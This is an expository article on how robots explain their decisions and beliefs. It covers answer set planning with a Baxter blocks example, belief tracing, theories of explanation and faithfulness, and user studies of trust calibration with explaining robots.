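# How robots explain their decisions and beliefs to the people they work with

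## A robot that plans with rules and facts

Explainable agency is the ability of a robot, or any program that makes decisions, to justify its decisions and the beliefs behind them to people who ask. They may ask why it did something, why it didn't do something else, or why it believes something. In the 1980s, researchers were already building programs that explained unexpected outcomes. Interest returned when machine learning spread to more applications and people could not easily tell why a trained model produced a particular output.

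Robots are a difficult case because a single robot usually mixes several kinds of software. It may recognise a cup with a neural network, decide what to do with the cup by applying rules that someone wrote, and move its arm with a third program that works only with angles and distances. Mohan Sridharan, Tiago Mota and their colleagues have studied such robots for some years. They start with the part that a person can read, a knowledge-based system that draws its conclusions from explicit facts and rules. The logic is fairly small, and an example with one table of toys can show nearly all of it.

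### The blocks on the table

*Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) describes a Baxter, a two-armed robot with a camera on each gripper, at a table with five to seven objects, such as coloured blocks, a toy pig, a tennis ball and an apple. A blue block sits on top of an orange one, and the robot's goal is to pick up the orange block. It picks up the blue block, puts it on the table, and then picks up the orange block.

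A person then asks the robot why it picked up the blue block first. It replies that it had to pick up the orange one, and "the orange block was below the blue block".

The answer is simple, but it matters because the robot built it from statements it had used to plan. A person can open the program and look at each of them.

### Facts, actions and three kinds of rule

A *fluent* is a property that actions can change, such as whether the blue block is on the orange block. A *static* stays the same whatever the robot does, such as a block's size or the shape of its surface. A *literal* is a basic statement or its negation, such as "the blue block is on the orange block" or "the blue block is not in the robot's hand". An *action* is something the robot can do, such as picking up a block. Time is divided into numbered *steps*, and each action takes the world from one step to the next. `holds(on(blue,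 orange), 0)` means that the blue block is on the orange block at step 0, and `occurs(pickup(robot, blue), 0)` means that the robot picks up the blue block at that step.

The general rules about the domain are its *axioms*. Capital letters in them stand for any object of the right kind, and the program fills in the names. Mota and Sridharan's table needs three sorts, given here in slightly shortened notation:

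- A causal law tells what an action brings about. Putting A down on B causes A to be on B: `putdown(R, A, B) causes on(A, B)`.
- A state constraint links facts that hold at the same moment. A is above B if B is below A: `above(A, B) if below(B, A)`.
- An executability condition rules an action out. The robot cannot pick up an object that is below another: `impossible pickup(R, A) if below(A, B)`.

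The robot's software automatically translates these into answer set programming (ASP), a language in which every rule has the form `head ← body`, which means that the head must be true whenever the body is true. The translation also adds the time steps.

```
holds(on(A, B), I+1)      ←  occurs(putdown(R, A, B), I)
holds(above(A, B), I)     ←  holds(below(B, A), I)
¬occurs(pickup(R, A), I)  ←  holds(below(A, B), I)
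```

The causal law reaches from step I to step I+1, while the other two stay inside a single step.

A working program needs more than these three axioms. It needs a causal law stating that picking up an object causes it to be in the hand, as in Mota's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Combining Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning with Data-driven Learning for Scene Understanding*. It also needs a condition that prevents the robot from picking up one object while it is holding another, as in *Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics*, a 2023 chapter by Sridharan. Putting an object down has to empty the hand, and lifting a block has to end its contact with whatever it was standing on. The program must also state that if A is on B then B is below A because, of the three axioms above, the causal law uses "on" and the executability condition uses "below".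 People wouldn't bother to mention this in conversation, but without it the robot will try to pull the orange block out from under the blue one.

### What an answer set is

An ASP solver takes a set of facts and rules and searches for *answer sets*. An answer set is one consistent set of conclusions that the facts and rules support. In a robot, an answer set represents the robot's beliefs about one possible course of events. "Belief" here means only a statement that the robot's reasoning currently treats as true.

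The definition depends on the difference between two kinds of negation. `¬a` means that the robot believes a to be false, while `not a` means only that the robot does not believe a to be true. A statement can therefore be true, false or unknown, and a rule's author has to choose which negation to write. For example, a rule might forbid putting a block down when it is not in the hand. Written with `¬`, the rule applies only when the robot believes that the block is not in the hand. Written with `not`, it also applies when the robot does not know whether the block is there, so `not` is safer if the gripper's sensor is unreliable.

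The weaker negation also allows for *defaults*, which are rules that hold unless there is evidence of an exception. One default in Mota's thesis is that a tower with a large object on top of a small one is typically unstable.

```
¬stable(A)  ←  above(A, B), large(A), small(B), not stable(A)
```

The last condition is the escape clause. The rule applies as long as nothing in the program supports the belief that A is stable.

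*An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) gives an exact test for an answer set that is easy to run by hand. You first guess a set of statements. You then delete every rule that has `not x` in its body for some x in the guess, and remove the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. The guess is an answer set if it is the smallest set of statements that satisfies the rules that are left.

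Suppose a large cube stands on a small can, and we guess that the cube is unstable. The guess does not include "the cube is stable", so the test keeps the default and removes its escape clause. The default then yields that the cube is unstable, which matches the guess. Now suppose we add the fact that someone has glued the tower together and the cube is stable. The test deletes the default, and the conclusion that the cube is unstable loses its only support and disappears. Reasoning in which a new premise can remove an old conclusion is called *non-monotonic*. Classical logic does not allow this, but a robot needs it all the time because its knowledge is partial and its cameras are fallible.

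A program can have several answer sets, or none. In an example from Eiter and colleagues, a manager sells an old donkey unless it is a musician, and a donkey is a musician unless the manager has sold it. This program has two answer sets, one in which the donkey is sold and one in which it is a musician. A *constraint* is a rule with an empty head that eliminates any answer set satisfying its body. The donkey is 25, so adding a constraint that no musician may be over 21 leaves only the answer set in which it is sold.

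The dialect of ASP these robots use includes *consistency-restoring rules*, which let the robot assume an exception to a default. The rules apply only when the program would otherwise contradict itself and have no answer set. In one of Mota's examples, a person tells Baxter to put the tennis ball on the blue block, but a default about small bases rules out stacking anything on that block. This conflicts with the goal, so the program assumes an exception and plans to put the ball there. Defaults can also describe the initial state and be ranked by priority. In Sridharan's example, books are usually in the library or, if not there, in the office.

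### Planning as a search for an answer set

To make the solver plan as well as draw conclusions, one writes a program whose answer sets are the plans. Vladimir Lifschitz named this answer set planning in 1999, and Son, Pontelli and colleagues survey later work in *Answer Set Planning* (2022). Their basic planner takes about ten rules and one constraint, while they estimate that a planner in a conventional programming language may take thousands of lines.

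The facts of the initial state and the axioms go in first. Then the author fixes a number of steps, n, and adds three things. The first addition lets the solver choose exactly one action at each step:

```
1 { occurs(A, T) : action(A) } 1  ←  time(T), T < n
```

Next comes inertia, the assumption that things stay as they are unless something changes them:

```
holds(F, T+1)  ←  holds(F, T), not holds(¬F, T+1)
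```

A matching rule does the same for properties that are false. Inertia is itself a default, and it means the programmer doesn't have to write that picking up the blue block leaves the pig where it was. The last addition is the constraint `← not goal`, which discards every candidate in which the goal does not hold at step n.

Son and colleagues state as a theorem that, for this encoding, a sequence of states and actions reaches the goal in n steps exactly when the program has an answer set containing those states and actions. The robot can therefore find a plan by finding an answer set.

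Here is that job for the orange block, leaving out the other objects. With n = 1 the only useful action is to pick up the orange block at once, and the executability condition forbids it because the orange block is below the blue one. There is no answer set. With n = 2 the last action must again be picking up the orange block, so the first must clear the way. The only action that does so is picking up the blue block, which leaves the blue block in the robot's hand, and a robot that is holding one object cannot pick up another. Again there is no answer set. With n = 3 there is one:

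| Step | Beliefs that matter | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `on(blue, orange)`, `below(orange, blue)`, `above(blue, orange)`, `¬in_hand(blue)`, `¬in_hand(orange)` | `pickup(robot, blue)` |
| 1 | `in_hand(blue)`, `¬on(blue, orange)`, `¬below(orange, blue)`, `¬in_hand(orange)` | `putdown(robot, blue, table)` |
| 2 | `on(blue, table)`, `¬in_hand(blue)`, `¬below(orange, blue)`, `¬in_hand(orange)` | `pickup(robot, orange)` |
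| 3 | `in_hand(orange)`, `on(blue, table)`, `¬in_hand(blue)` | none: the goal holds |

Each row follows from the one before. Lifting the blue block puts it in the hand and ends its contact with the orange block. "Below" also stops being true, at least if it is encoded as a *defined fluent*. *REBA* (2015), a paper that sets out the architecture behind much of this work, uses this term for a fluent that does not persist by inertia and is false as soon as none of its defining rules supports it. Putting the blue block down gives `on(blue, table)` by the causal law and empties the hand. The other facts stay the same by inertia. At step 2, nothing forbids picking up the orange block.

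Baxter has two arms, so someone watching might wonder why it needed the middle action when it could have kept the blue block in one gripper and picked up the orange block with the other. The condition in the program applies to the robot as a whole and does not distinguish its hands, so the planner treats it as having only one. An explanation built from these rules would accurately describe how the robot reached its plan but might still puzzle the person who asked.

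The plan in the table may not be the only one of its length. If another block with a flat top stood free nearby, the robot could equally well put the blue block there, and the program would have a second answer set. The rules given here don't rank the two plans. Adding axioms usually reduces the number of candidate plans, sometimes by a lot. In one of Mota's simulated scenes, the goal was to clear a red box partly hidden behind a white box and a toy duck. The robot found eight plans, all correct, when it had all its axioms, but as many as 90, many of them wrong, when some axioms were missing.

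A correct plan can still fail when a robot carries it out. Son and colleagues use the term *optimistic plan* for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal in at least one of the ways things could turn out. If every action has only one possible outcome, an optimistic plan is the same as an ordinary plan. But actions on a real tabletop can fail. Mota and Sridharan put the error rate of manipulation at roughly 15%, so their robot plans again when necessary.

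### The parts of the robot and where its reasons are

The planner is part of what Mota and Sridharan call an integrated robot system. Sridharan describes this system as a logician, a statistician and an explorer working together. The logician is the ASP program, which plans in coarse terms such as rooms and whole objects. The statistician carries out each coarse action as a series of finer ones, at a level of detail that goes down to the cells of a grid on the floor. It works with probabilities because sensors and motors are unreliable. The explorer revises the rules when events do not match them.

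The tabletop robot's cameras supply images, and probabilistic vision software identifies the objects, their attributes and the spatial relations between them. The robot turns detections with high enough probability into plain facts for the logical planner. To judge whether a stack is stable or whether one object hides another, the robot tries logic first. If logic gives no answer, or a wrong one in training, the robot passes the relevant part of the image to a neural network. The logical planner produces the list of actions, and a motion planner turns an action such as "pick up the blue block" into an arm movement.

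A person can read the robot's reasons in the logical planner's facts, axioms and answer sets. The robot may have learned some of these axioms, since its learning method can produce rules in the same notation as the handwritten ones. An example from Sridharan's chapter is the rule that an object on top of something with an irregular surface is unstable.

The robot's other parts provide much less material for explanations. Mota's thesis describes the internal workings of deep networks as difficult to interpret, and a network that classifies a tower as unstable outputs a label with no rule attached. The vision software can supply a probability that the blue block is on the orange one, which measures confidence but hardly gives a reason. The motion planner can supply only a trajectory. If someone asks why the gripper came in from the left, the robot cannot answer from the literals in its ASP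 program, because they use "left" and "right" to describe where objects stand, not how the arm moves.

Even in the logical part, readable rules do not fully explain a result. Eiter and colleagues point out that an ASP program has no explicit control flow, so its users may struggle to see why the solver returned a particular result. The solver returns a finished set of literals, rather than going through the plan step by step like the table above. That set includes `¬occurs(pickup(robot, orange), 0)`, but nothing in it shows which axiom produced that literal. Mota and Sridharan recover this connection with a separate procedure, belief tracing, which works backwards from a conclusion through the axioms that support it.

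## What counts as an explanation

When belief tracing finds the axiom behind `¬occurs(pickup(robot, orange), 0)`, the robot has a reason for not picking up the orange block at first, but the person at the table doesn't know it yet. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which surveys more than 250 social science publications, Miller (2017) argues that extracting and displaying a chain of causes is only causal attribution, whereas an explanation answers a why-question.

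A robot's *explanation* is an answer to a person's question that gives the robot's reasons for a decision or belief. It is *faithful* if those reasons actually produced the decision or belief, rather than merely sounding right. Baxter's reply about the blue block is faithful because the planner used the fact that the orange block was below it, and would have found a shorter plan without that fact.

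*Transparency* is the degree to which a person can find out what the robot is doing, what it believes and why. Explanations contribute to it, but so do predictable behaviour and a screen that shows the current plan. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) varied the robot's explanations and the predictability of its behaviour separately, and predictability by itself changed the robot's overall transparency score.

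Other writers use "transparency" more narrowly. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) follows a robotics convention in which transparency mostly concerns what a robot does and how, while explainability also covers why. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) calls a system transparent only if its account of a decision is both faithful and easy for the intended user to understand. A robot that announces its next action in plain English would be transparent under the first definition but could fail the second.

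*Interpretability* usually describes a trained model, whether or not anyone has asked about a particular output. Miller uses the term to mean the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. A small decision tree is interpretable because a person can follow its branches. Rosenfeld and Richardson note that people need a separate tool to understand a deep network. Such a tool may only approximate the network's logic, so its output can be easy to understand but unfaithful to the network.

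### Traces, strategies and deep reasons

Researchers who built knowledge-based systems had to decide early on what an answer should contain. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) identifies three approaches in their programs. A *reasoning trace* lists the rules and facts that led to a conclusion. A *strategic explanation* describes how the program approached the problem, and a *deep explanation* links the conclusion to a causal model of the subject. Southwick's example is a program that identifies a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead engine. The right-hand column applies the same three categories to the blocks.

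| Type | Why blame the fuel filter? | Why not pick up the orange block first? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The user said that the engine spluttered, and a rule links that symptom to the filter. | The orange block was below the blue one, and a rule forbids picking up an object that is below another. |
| Strategic | There were three subsystems to check, and the symptoms pointed to the fuel system. | The planner tried short plans before longer ones, and no plan of one or two steps reached the goal. |
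| Deep | A clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. | Pulling out the lower block would bring down the upper one. |

Baxter's program contains everything needed for the trace. The strategic answer would also require a record of the plan lengths the solver had tried, which an answer set does not include. Baxter cannot give the deep answer, because the executability condition only forbids the action and none of the rules given earlier represents a falling block.

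Southwick describes the same gap in MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s. One of its rules withheld the antibiotic tetracycline from children under seven because the drug discolours young children's teeth. The rule did not mention teeth, so a trace of it could not give the reason. William Clancey discovered how much this mattered when he tried to use MYCIN's rules for teaching. Southwick concludes that "shallow rules give shallow explanations". Traces also have lesser faults. They repeat the programmer's variable names, include rules that exist only for book-keeping or speed, and give a novice the same answer they give the system's designer.

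### How a program can find its own reasons

Johnson's (1994) program Debrief, described in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, answers questions about the missions of a simulated fighter pilot without using rule traces. If a user asks why the pilot started using its weapons, Debrief recalls the situation and reruns the decision in a copy of the problem disconnected from the flight simulator. It then removes features of the situation one at a time. If the simulated pilot chooses a different action, the missing feature mattered. The weapons decision took seven reruns, two to establish that the approaching aircraft was relevant and five to find out which facts about it were, including that it was hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack.

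Debrief explains a decision by citing factors rather than individual rules. It includes a factor only if removing it changes the decision, which helps keep the explanation faithful. When US Naval Reserve pilots tried Debrief, they often wanted to question its statements about the situation as well as its actions, so Johnson added explanations of beliefs. To explain a belief, Debrief searches its memory for the point at which the belief arose, identifies the decision that introduced it, and then looks for the factors behind that decision.

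Removing facts doesn't reveal every reason, though. Johnson reports that Debrief may not detect when a decision depended on the absence of something. That would matter for Baxter, whose default about towers applies only while nothing supports the belief that the tower is stable. Exposing this condition requires adding a fact, such as the presence of glue, rather than removing one.

The test can also miss a reason when another reason is sufficient on its own. Suppose Baxter is holding the toy pig while the orange block is under the blue one. Two executability conditions prevent Baxter from picking up the orange block, one because the block is under something and one because Baxter's hand is full. If either fact is removed, the other still prevents the action, so a test that removes one fact at a time identifies neither as a reason.

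The term *explainable agency* comes from Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, a short paper that Sridharan co-wrote. It requires four abilities of a robot or other agent:

- explaining the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives and what it expected from each;
- reporting the actions it carried out, in more or less detail as appropriate;
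- explaining how events departed from the plan and how it adapted;
- putting all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

To do this, they argue, the agent needs a notation that can express its choices and criteria, an episodic memory that records them, and a way to find the relevant part of that memory to answer a question. Baxter's answer set covers some of this, since it records the states and actions of one successful plan. It contains nothing about the candidates that failed, so the robot has to reconstruct its reasons for rejecting them. Langley and colleagues also warn that an agent with all four abilities may still explain badly. They suggest checking whether people can predict its behaviour after talking to it.

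### What people want from an answer

Even with a perfect memory, a robot must choose which reasons to mention. Miller's survey is most useful for this choice. He concludes that human explanations are contrastive, selected and social.

Explanations are contrastive because people ask why one thing happened rather than another that they had in mind. Miller calls the thing that happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. A good answer cites a difference between the two. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) illustrates this with the question of why a bird is not a magpie. Citing its beak and feathers would explain nothing, since magpies have those too. A better answer would cite the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan. Knowing the foil also shortens the answer. A program can explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" by citing the creature's six legs, even though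 six legs alone don't make a creature a beetle. People often leave the foil unsaid, so the robot has to ask for it or guess.

Explanations are selected: people pick one or two causes from a list that may be endless. They are also social, because the explainer fits the answer to what the listener seems to believe already. Miller also warns that people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying as an explanation unless a cause comes with it, and this applies to any robot with probabilistic sensors.

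Philosophers still disagree about whether every explanation is contrastive. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber also allow for plain questions of fact, which people typically ask out of curiosity and which call for an unbroken causal story. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks that traditional theories could account for them even if they were. A robot's designer probably doesn't need to settle this, because people tend to ask for explanations when something surprises them, and a surprised person usually has a foil in mind. The person who asked Baxter why it picked up the blue block *first* had presumably expected it to start with the orange one.

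### What a robot's belief is

Langley and colleagues want robots to speak of beliefs and goals because people already explain behaviour that way. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a boy who opened a window. His action can be explained by a belief (he thought someone was outside) or by a goal (he wanted to see who was outside). Baxter's reply about the blocks included one belief and one goal.

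De Graaf and Malle analysed people's verbal explanations of robot behaviour and found that these also referred to beliefs and desires. People also brought in purposes in the two surveys of *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), in which 54 people explained what vehicles did in 14 driving scenarios and 356 judged the explanations.

When a literal is called a belief, the robot's plans and further conclusions can depend on it, even if it is false, but the word does not imply that the robot is aware of anything. Anyone with access to the program can check what the robot believes by looking in the answer set, for example to see whether Baxter believes that the blue block is on the orange one.

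This use of the word is stricter than the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) gives the example of someone who says that a robotic vacuum cleaner wants to go to the kitchen. That description might help them predict the robot's route quite well, even if its software stored nothing about kitchens or wants.

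A common objection is that such talk encourages people to overestimate the robot. This seems most likely to do harm when people assume the robot is rational. Someone who hears that Baxter believes the blue block is on the orange one will assume Baxter also believes the orange block is below the blue one, but the program reaches that conclusion only if somebody has written the axiom that connects "on" with "below".

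It is less clear that people also think the robot has a mind. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, points out that a person can attribute beliefs to a robot without thinking the beliefs really exist, and that de Graaf and Malle did not set out to determine whether their participants thought they did. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* used a questionnaire with photographs of the humanoid robot iCub, and people's choices leaned somewhat towards mechanical explanations over mental ones. For a robot with readable answer sets, the word "belief" seems acceptable, as long as people can also find out what the robot fails to infer from its beliefs.

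### Behaviour that people understand as they watch

A robot can prevent some questions by acting in ways that observers can follow. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, classify such behaviour by its effect on the observer. *Legible* behaviour reduces doubt about which goal the robot is pursuing. When the goal is known, *predictable* behaviour reduces doubt about which plan the robot will follow, and an *explicable* plan is close to what the observer expects. *Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* (2020) credits Dragan and colleagues with a mathematical model of robot movement that separates legibility, an observer's ability to anticipate the goal, from predictability, the ability to anticipate the trajectory.

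Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the terms with a robot that crosses a grid and cannot go backwards. When there are three possible goals ahead, a legible route reveals the real one at the first move. When the observer knows the goal, the explicable route goes straight to it. The robot may prefer a detour because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall on the direct route. An observer who doesn't know about the arm sees only a needlessly long path.

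The robot could then use explicable planning, which means changing its decision to suit the observer without explaining anything. It would take the direct route and risk its arm. Or it could give an explanation, which leaves the decision unchanged. It would take the detour and tell the observer about the arm, which would also correct the observer's beliefs about the robot.

### Four borderline cases

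A complete log of a robot's reasoning is faithful, since it leaves nothing out, but it is not an explanation, because it doesn't select anything or respond to a question. Johnson's simulated pilot fires more than 6,000 rules in a typical run, and a printout of them would help few people. A programmer with a search tool may be able to use the log to find out why the robot acted, but the person working beside it cannot. Putting the log into sentences would not necessarily help. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, observe that robot narratives drawn from formal knowledge are mostly truthful but too verbose and complex for many users. The log is still worth keeping as raw material for answers.

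A reason can also be true and faithful without answering the question. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opened a door because she was hot. That explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for either. Suppose that Baxter puts the blue block on the table when it could have put it on a green block with a flat top. Someone asks why it chose the table rather than the green block, and it replies that it had to clear the orange one. That was its reason for moving the blue block, but it was an equally good reason to use the green block. The faithful answer is that both plans were equally long, no rule ranked one above the other, and the solver happened to return this one. People may find that disappointing, but it tells them that they can ask for the green block next time or add a rule.

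Baxter might instead reply that the table is steadier. That may well be true, but if no rule in the program compares how steady two surfaces are, steadiness played no part in the choice. Rosenfeld and Richardson would call the reply a *justification*, a case for accepting the decision that need not be connected to how the system reached it. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, argues that plausible rationalisations after the fact should not count as explanations of an agent's behaviour. Miller recognises that they are tempting when the aim is to win a person's trust, since a convincing reason may seem more useful than the true cause. But anyone who believes the reply about steadiness will expect Baxter to avoid wobbly surfaces in future, and nothing in its program makes it do so. Southwick judges an explanation by whether it enables the user to act on a conclusion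 or refute it, and a user given an invented reason would be refuting something that played no part in the robot's decision.

Finally, a robot's movement can show its goal without words. If Baxter swings its arm wide of the tennis ball early on, a person can tell that it is reaching for the apple. This makes the robot more transparent, but it is not an explanation, because the movement gives no reason for choosing the apple. The person also has to know the options to infer the goal. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) describes an office robot whose route rules out fetching the mail. The route reveals that the robot is going for coffee only if the observer knows that coffee and mail are the only possibilities. Even then the route counts as inexplicable, because the observer would expect a different route to the coffee and may well ask why the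 robot went that way.

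## Does explaining make a robot a better partner?

An observer who finds the office robot's route odd can ask about it, but answering takes time and attention, and the robot might fetch the coffee just as well without answering. Researchers who build robots that explain themselves often assume the exchange is worthwhile. In 2019 Sridharan's group opened its theory of robot explanation with the claim that robots can collaborate with people more effectively if they can describe their decisions and beliefs. The group ran 10,000 simulated trials to measure how reliably and quickly a robot could construct such descriptions, and left studies with people to later work.

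The claim depends on five premises:

1. People who work with a robot need to predict what it will do and know when to rely on it.
2. The robot's behaviour alone often doesn't tell them enough.
3. A stated reason makes their *mental model* more accurate, meaning their picture of what the robot knows, wants and can do.
4. A more accurate mental model improves the joint work.
5. The improvement is worth more than the time and attention that explanations cost.

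A trust score records a person's opinion of the robot, not how well the two work together, yet many experimenters measure little else. A team needs *calibrated trust*, which means relying on the robot when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, note that undertrust can leave a worker overloaded, while overtrust can lead to damaged equipment or a collision. People can also be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood, and a person who understands a robot well may still do the job badly.

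### A scout that is sometimes wrong

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) measured trust, understanding, reliance and performance separately. The researchers recruited 160 people online and analysed data from 140. Each person searched a simulated town with a robot scout, in three missions of eight buildings each. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the person decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to search the whole town again. Wearing the gear everywhere was safe but slow, because it took time to put on and take off.

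Some participants had a robot that was always right. The others had one with a faulty camera, which sometimes missed armed gunmen, so that the robot called a dangerous building safe. Either robot might give no explanation, a confidence level ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") or a report of what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had picked up. Software generated these messages from the robot's own decision model, so they reflected what the robot had actually sensed or calculated. Each participant worked with one kind of robot and one kind of message throughout. For the faulty robot, the averages were:

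| Measure | No explanation | Confidence level | Sensor report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions about the gear | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

Both kinds of explanation produced statistically significant gains on every measure except the share of recommendations that people followed.

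The row for correct decisions is the most informative. The robot was wrong about 16.7% of the time, so a person who always obeyed it would have decided correctly about 83% of the time. People without explanations did worse than that, while people with explanations did better, so they must have overruled the robot on some of the occasions when it was wrong. The sensor report made this possible when the camera found nothing but the microphone picked up an unfriendly conversation. The confidence level helped less directly, by dropping when the sensors disagreed. This is fairly good evidence of calibrated trust, and it comes from what people did rather than what they said about the robot.

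Explanations made no significant difference when the robot was always right. This limits the premise about knowing when to rely on a robot. The best policy with a robot that never errs is to obey it, and people can learn that without being given reasons. One could reply that such robots are rare. Mota and Sridharan estimate that Baxter's manipulation fails roughly 15% of the time. People may also underuse a reliable robot, and participants ignored about 7% of the perfect scout's recommendations when it gave no reasons. But explanations didn't fix this. Participants who saw confidence levels ignored about 12%. That difference could be chance, though seeing "78%" next to correct advice might make someone doubt it.

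A companion paper by the same researchers, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), covers a larger set of 220 recruits. (A POMDP is a standard mathematical model for choosing actions when observations are unreliable.) The researchers excluded 18 people who had skipped questions or left early, all from groups that received explanations. Those who remained in these groups may have been more patient or attentive than average, which would make explanations look better than they are. The gap between 52% and 97% of missions is probably too wide for this to explain all of it. The two papers give the same figures for the conditions they share, so they amount to one experiment and not a replication.

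### What people can learn by watching

The participants who got no explanations still found out whether the robot had been right each time they entered a building, but they made the wrong choice about the gear more than a quarter of the time. They learned from this feedback that the robot made mistakes, but got little help in deciding which of its "safe" reports to doubt.

Sometimes a person cannot see the facts behind a robot's decision. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a firefighting game in which a robot declines to help the player with a fire because it is evacuating a bystander the player cannot see. To the player, the robot looks much like one that has stopped cooperating.

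People can't always tell why a robot behaves as it does by watching it. Someone who watches Baxter for an afternoon will notice that it never holds one block while reaching for another with its free arm. They won't learn whether a motor is broken or a rule forbids it, and the rule would be much easier to change.

The main objection is that the benefit of an explanation fades as people gain experience with the robot. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, had people supervise a robot while doing a task of their own, and inferred trust from how they managed the two tasks. People who received an explanation trusted the robot more at first, but after several trials those who had received none trusted it just as much. In a case like this, an explanation is useful to a visitor or a new colleague but matters less to someone who has worked beside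 the robot for a month.

So the premise about behaviour seems right for rare faults, hidden circumstances and first encounters, but it is weaker for a robot that does the same visible job every day. The experiment also shows that surveys can miss changes in trust, since participants changed how they divided their work but their survey answers did not reflect this.

### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

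A reason can only improve someone's mental model if it is true and the person takes it in correctly. Experimenters seldom check both.

Wang, Pynadath and Hill measured understanding by asking people to rate statements such as "I understand the robot's decision-making process". People who saw a confidence level gave much higher ratings than people who saw nothing, even though the number didn't show how the robot decided. They could use it to choose whether to wear the gear, but not to tell a technician that the camera was broken. The researchers found this concerning and acknowledge that they don't know whether participants understood as much as they claimed. Participants also said they understood the always-right robot better than the faulty one (5.84 against 4.80), although both made decisions in the same way, so the ratings may partly reflect how well the missions went.

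Results for an earlier version of the sensor report show even more clearly that people can feel they understand a robot better without working better with it. In the companion paper, some robots reported on only the chemical sensor and the camera. In the first analysis, this report raised only people's self-rated understanding. Teams with the faulty robot succeeded in 43.0% of their missions, compared with 52.2% for teams without any explanation, a difference that was not significant. The report was accurate, since the camera had detected nobody, but it did not help people who had come to doubt the camera work out whether there was a gunman inside. When the report included the microphone, the success rate was 93.7%.

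The microphone's "friendly conversation" in the sensor report is evidence about the building as much as it is a reason for the robot's verdict. Participants may therefore have done better because they had an extra source of information about danger, and might have done as well with a microphone and no robot. This doubt applies less to the confidence level, which describes the robot's own assessment and worked equally well. Confidence scores may not help reliably in other settings, though. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of people working with software agents, reported shortcomings in confidence scores and found benefits in counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the agent's decision.

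Asking people to predict what a robot will do tests their mental model better than asking them for a rating, because a prediction can be wrong. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used both measures. The robot in the study had learned to open medicine bottles with safety caps from 64 human demonstrations. Its software included a grammar of action sequences, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, and a neural network that predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. Participants watched the robot work while seeing one form of explanation, rated their trust in the robot, and then predicted its actions in new runs without any explanation.

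The form of explanation affected both trust and the accuracy of the predictions. Detailed real-time visualisations of the robot's internal decisions produced more trust than a text summary, which listed the key actions as pushing and twisting the cap three times each. The summary described what the robot did but not why, so it is a rather weak example of a verbal explanation. The participants also only watched the robot and did not share a task with it.

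Edmonds and colleagues also found that the forms of explanation people trusted most did not necessarily come from the parts of the software that contributed most to opening the bottle. A designer who chose explanations by their trust ratings could therefore end up describing the parts that contributed less.

Researchers pay even less attention to whether the stated reasons are true. In *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025) examined eight studies in which people attributed mental states to robots or robots modelled people's beliefs and wishes. All eight included an evaluation with people, but only two had at least 100 participants, and none checked whether the explanations matched the robot's internal reasoning. An invented reason could therefore have scored well in any of them. If Baxter gave its made-up answer about the steadier table,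 people might well rate it highly and come away with a worse mental model than before.

Some evidence, mostly indirect, therefore suggests that giving reasons improves people's mental models of robots. The best evidence is that people made better decisions when they had accurate information about a faulty scout. Robots with readable axioms allow a better test, because an experimenter can compare the robot's answer with the rule behind its decision and then check whether the listener can apply that rule to a new case.

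### Trust and overtrust

The firefighting game shows what a rise in trust can and can't establish. Webb and colleagues split 38 participants into two groups of 19. Some fires needed both the player and the robot. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help. One group read "I'm busy." The other read that the robot couldn't come because it first had to help someone evacuate the building. The robot returned after 30 seconds in both versions, and the rest of the game was the same.

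Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at intervals. The explanation did little to limit the initial drop in trust. The average fell from 7.95 to 4.74 with the explanation and from 8.11 to 4.26 with the curt refusal. But by the end of the game, trust had recovered to 7.89 among players who had read the explanation and to only 6.21 among the others, a significant difference.

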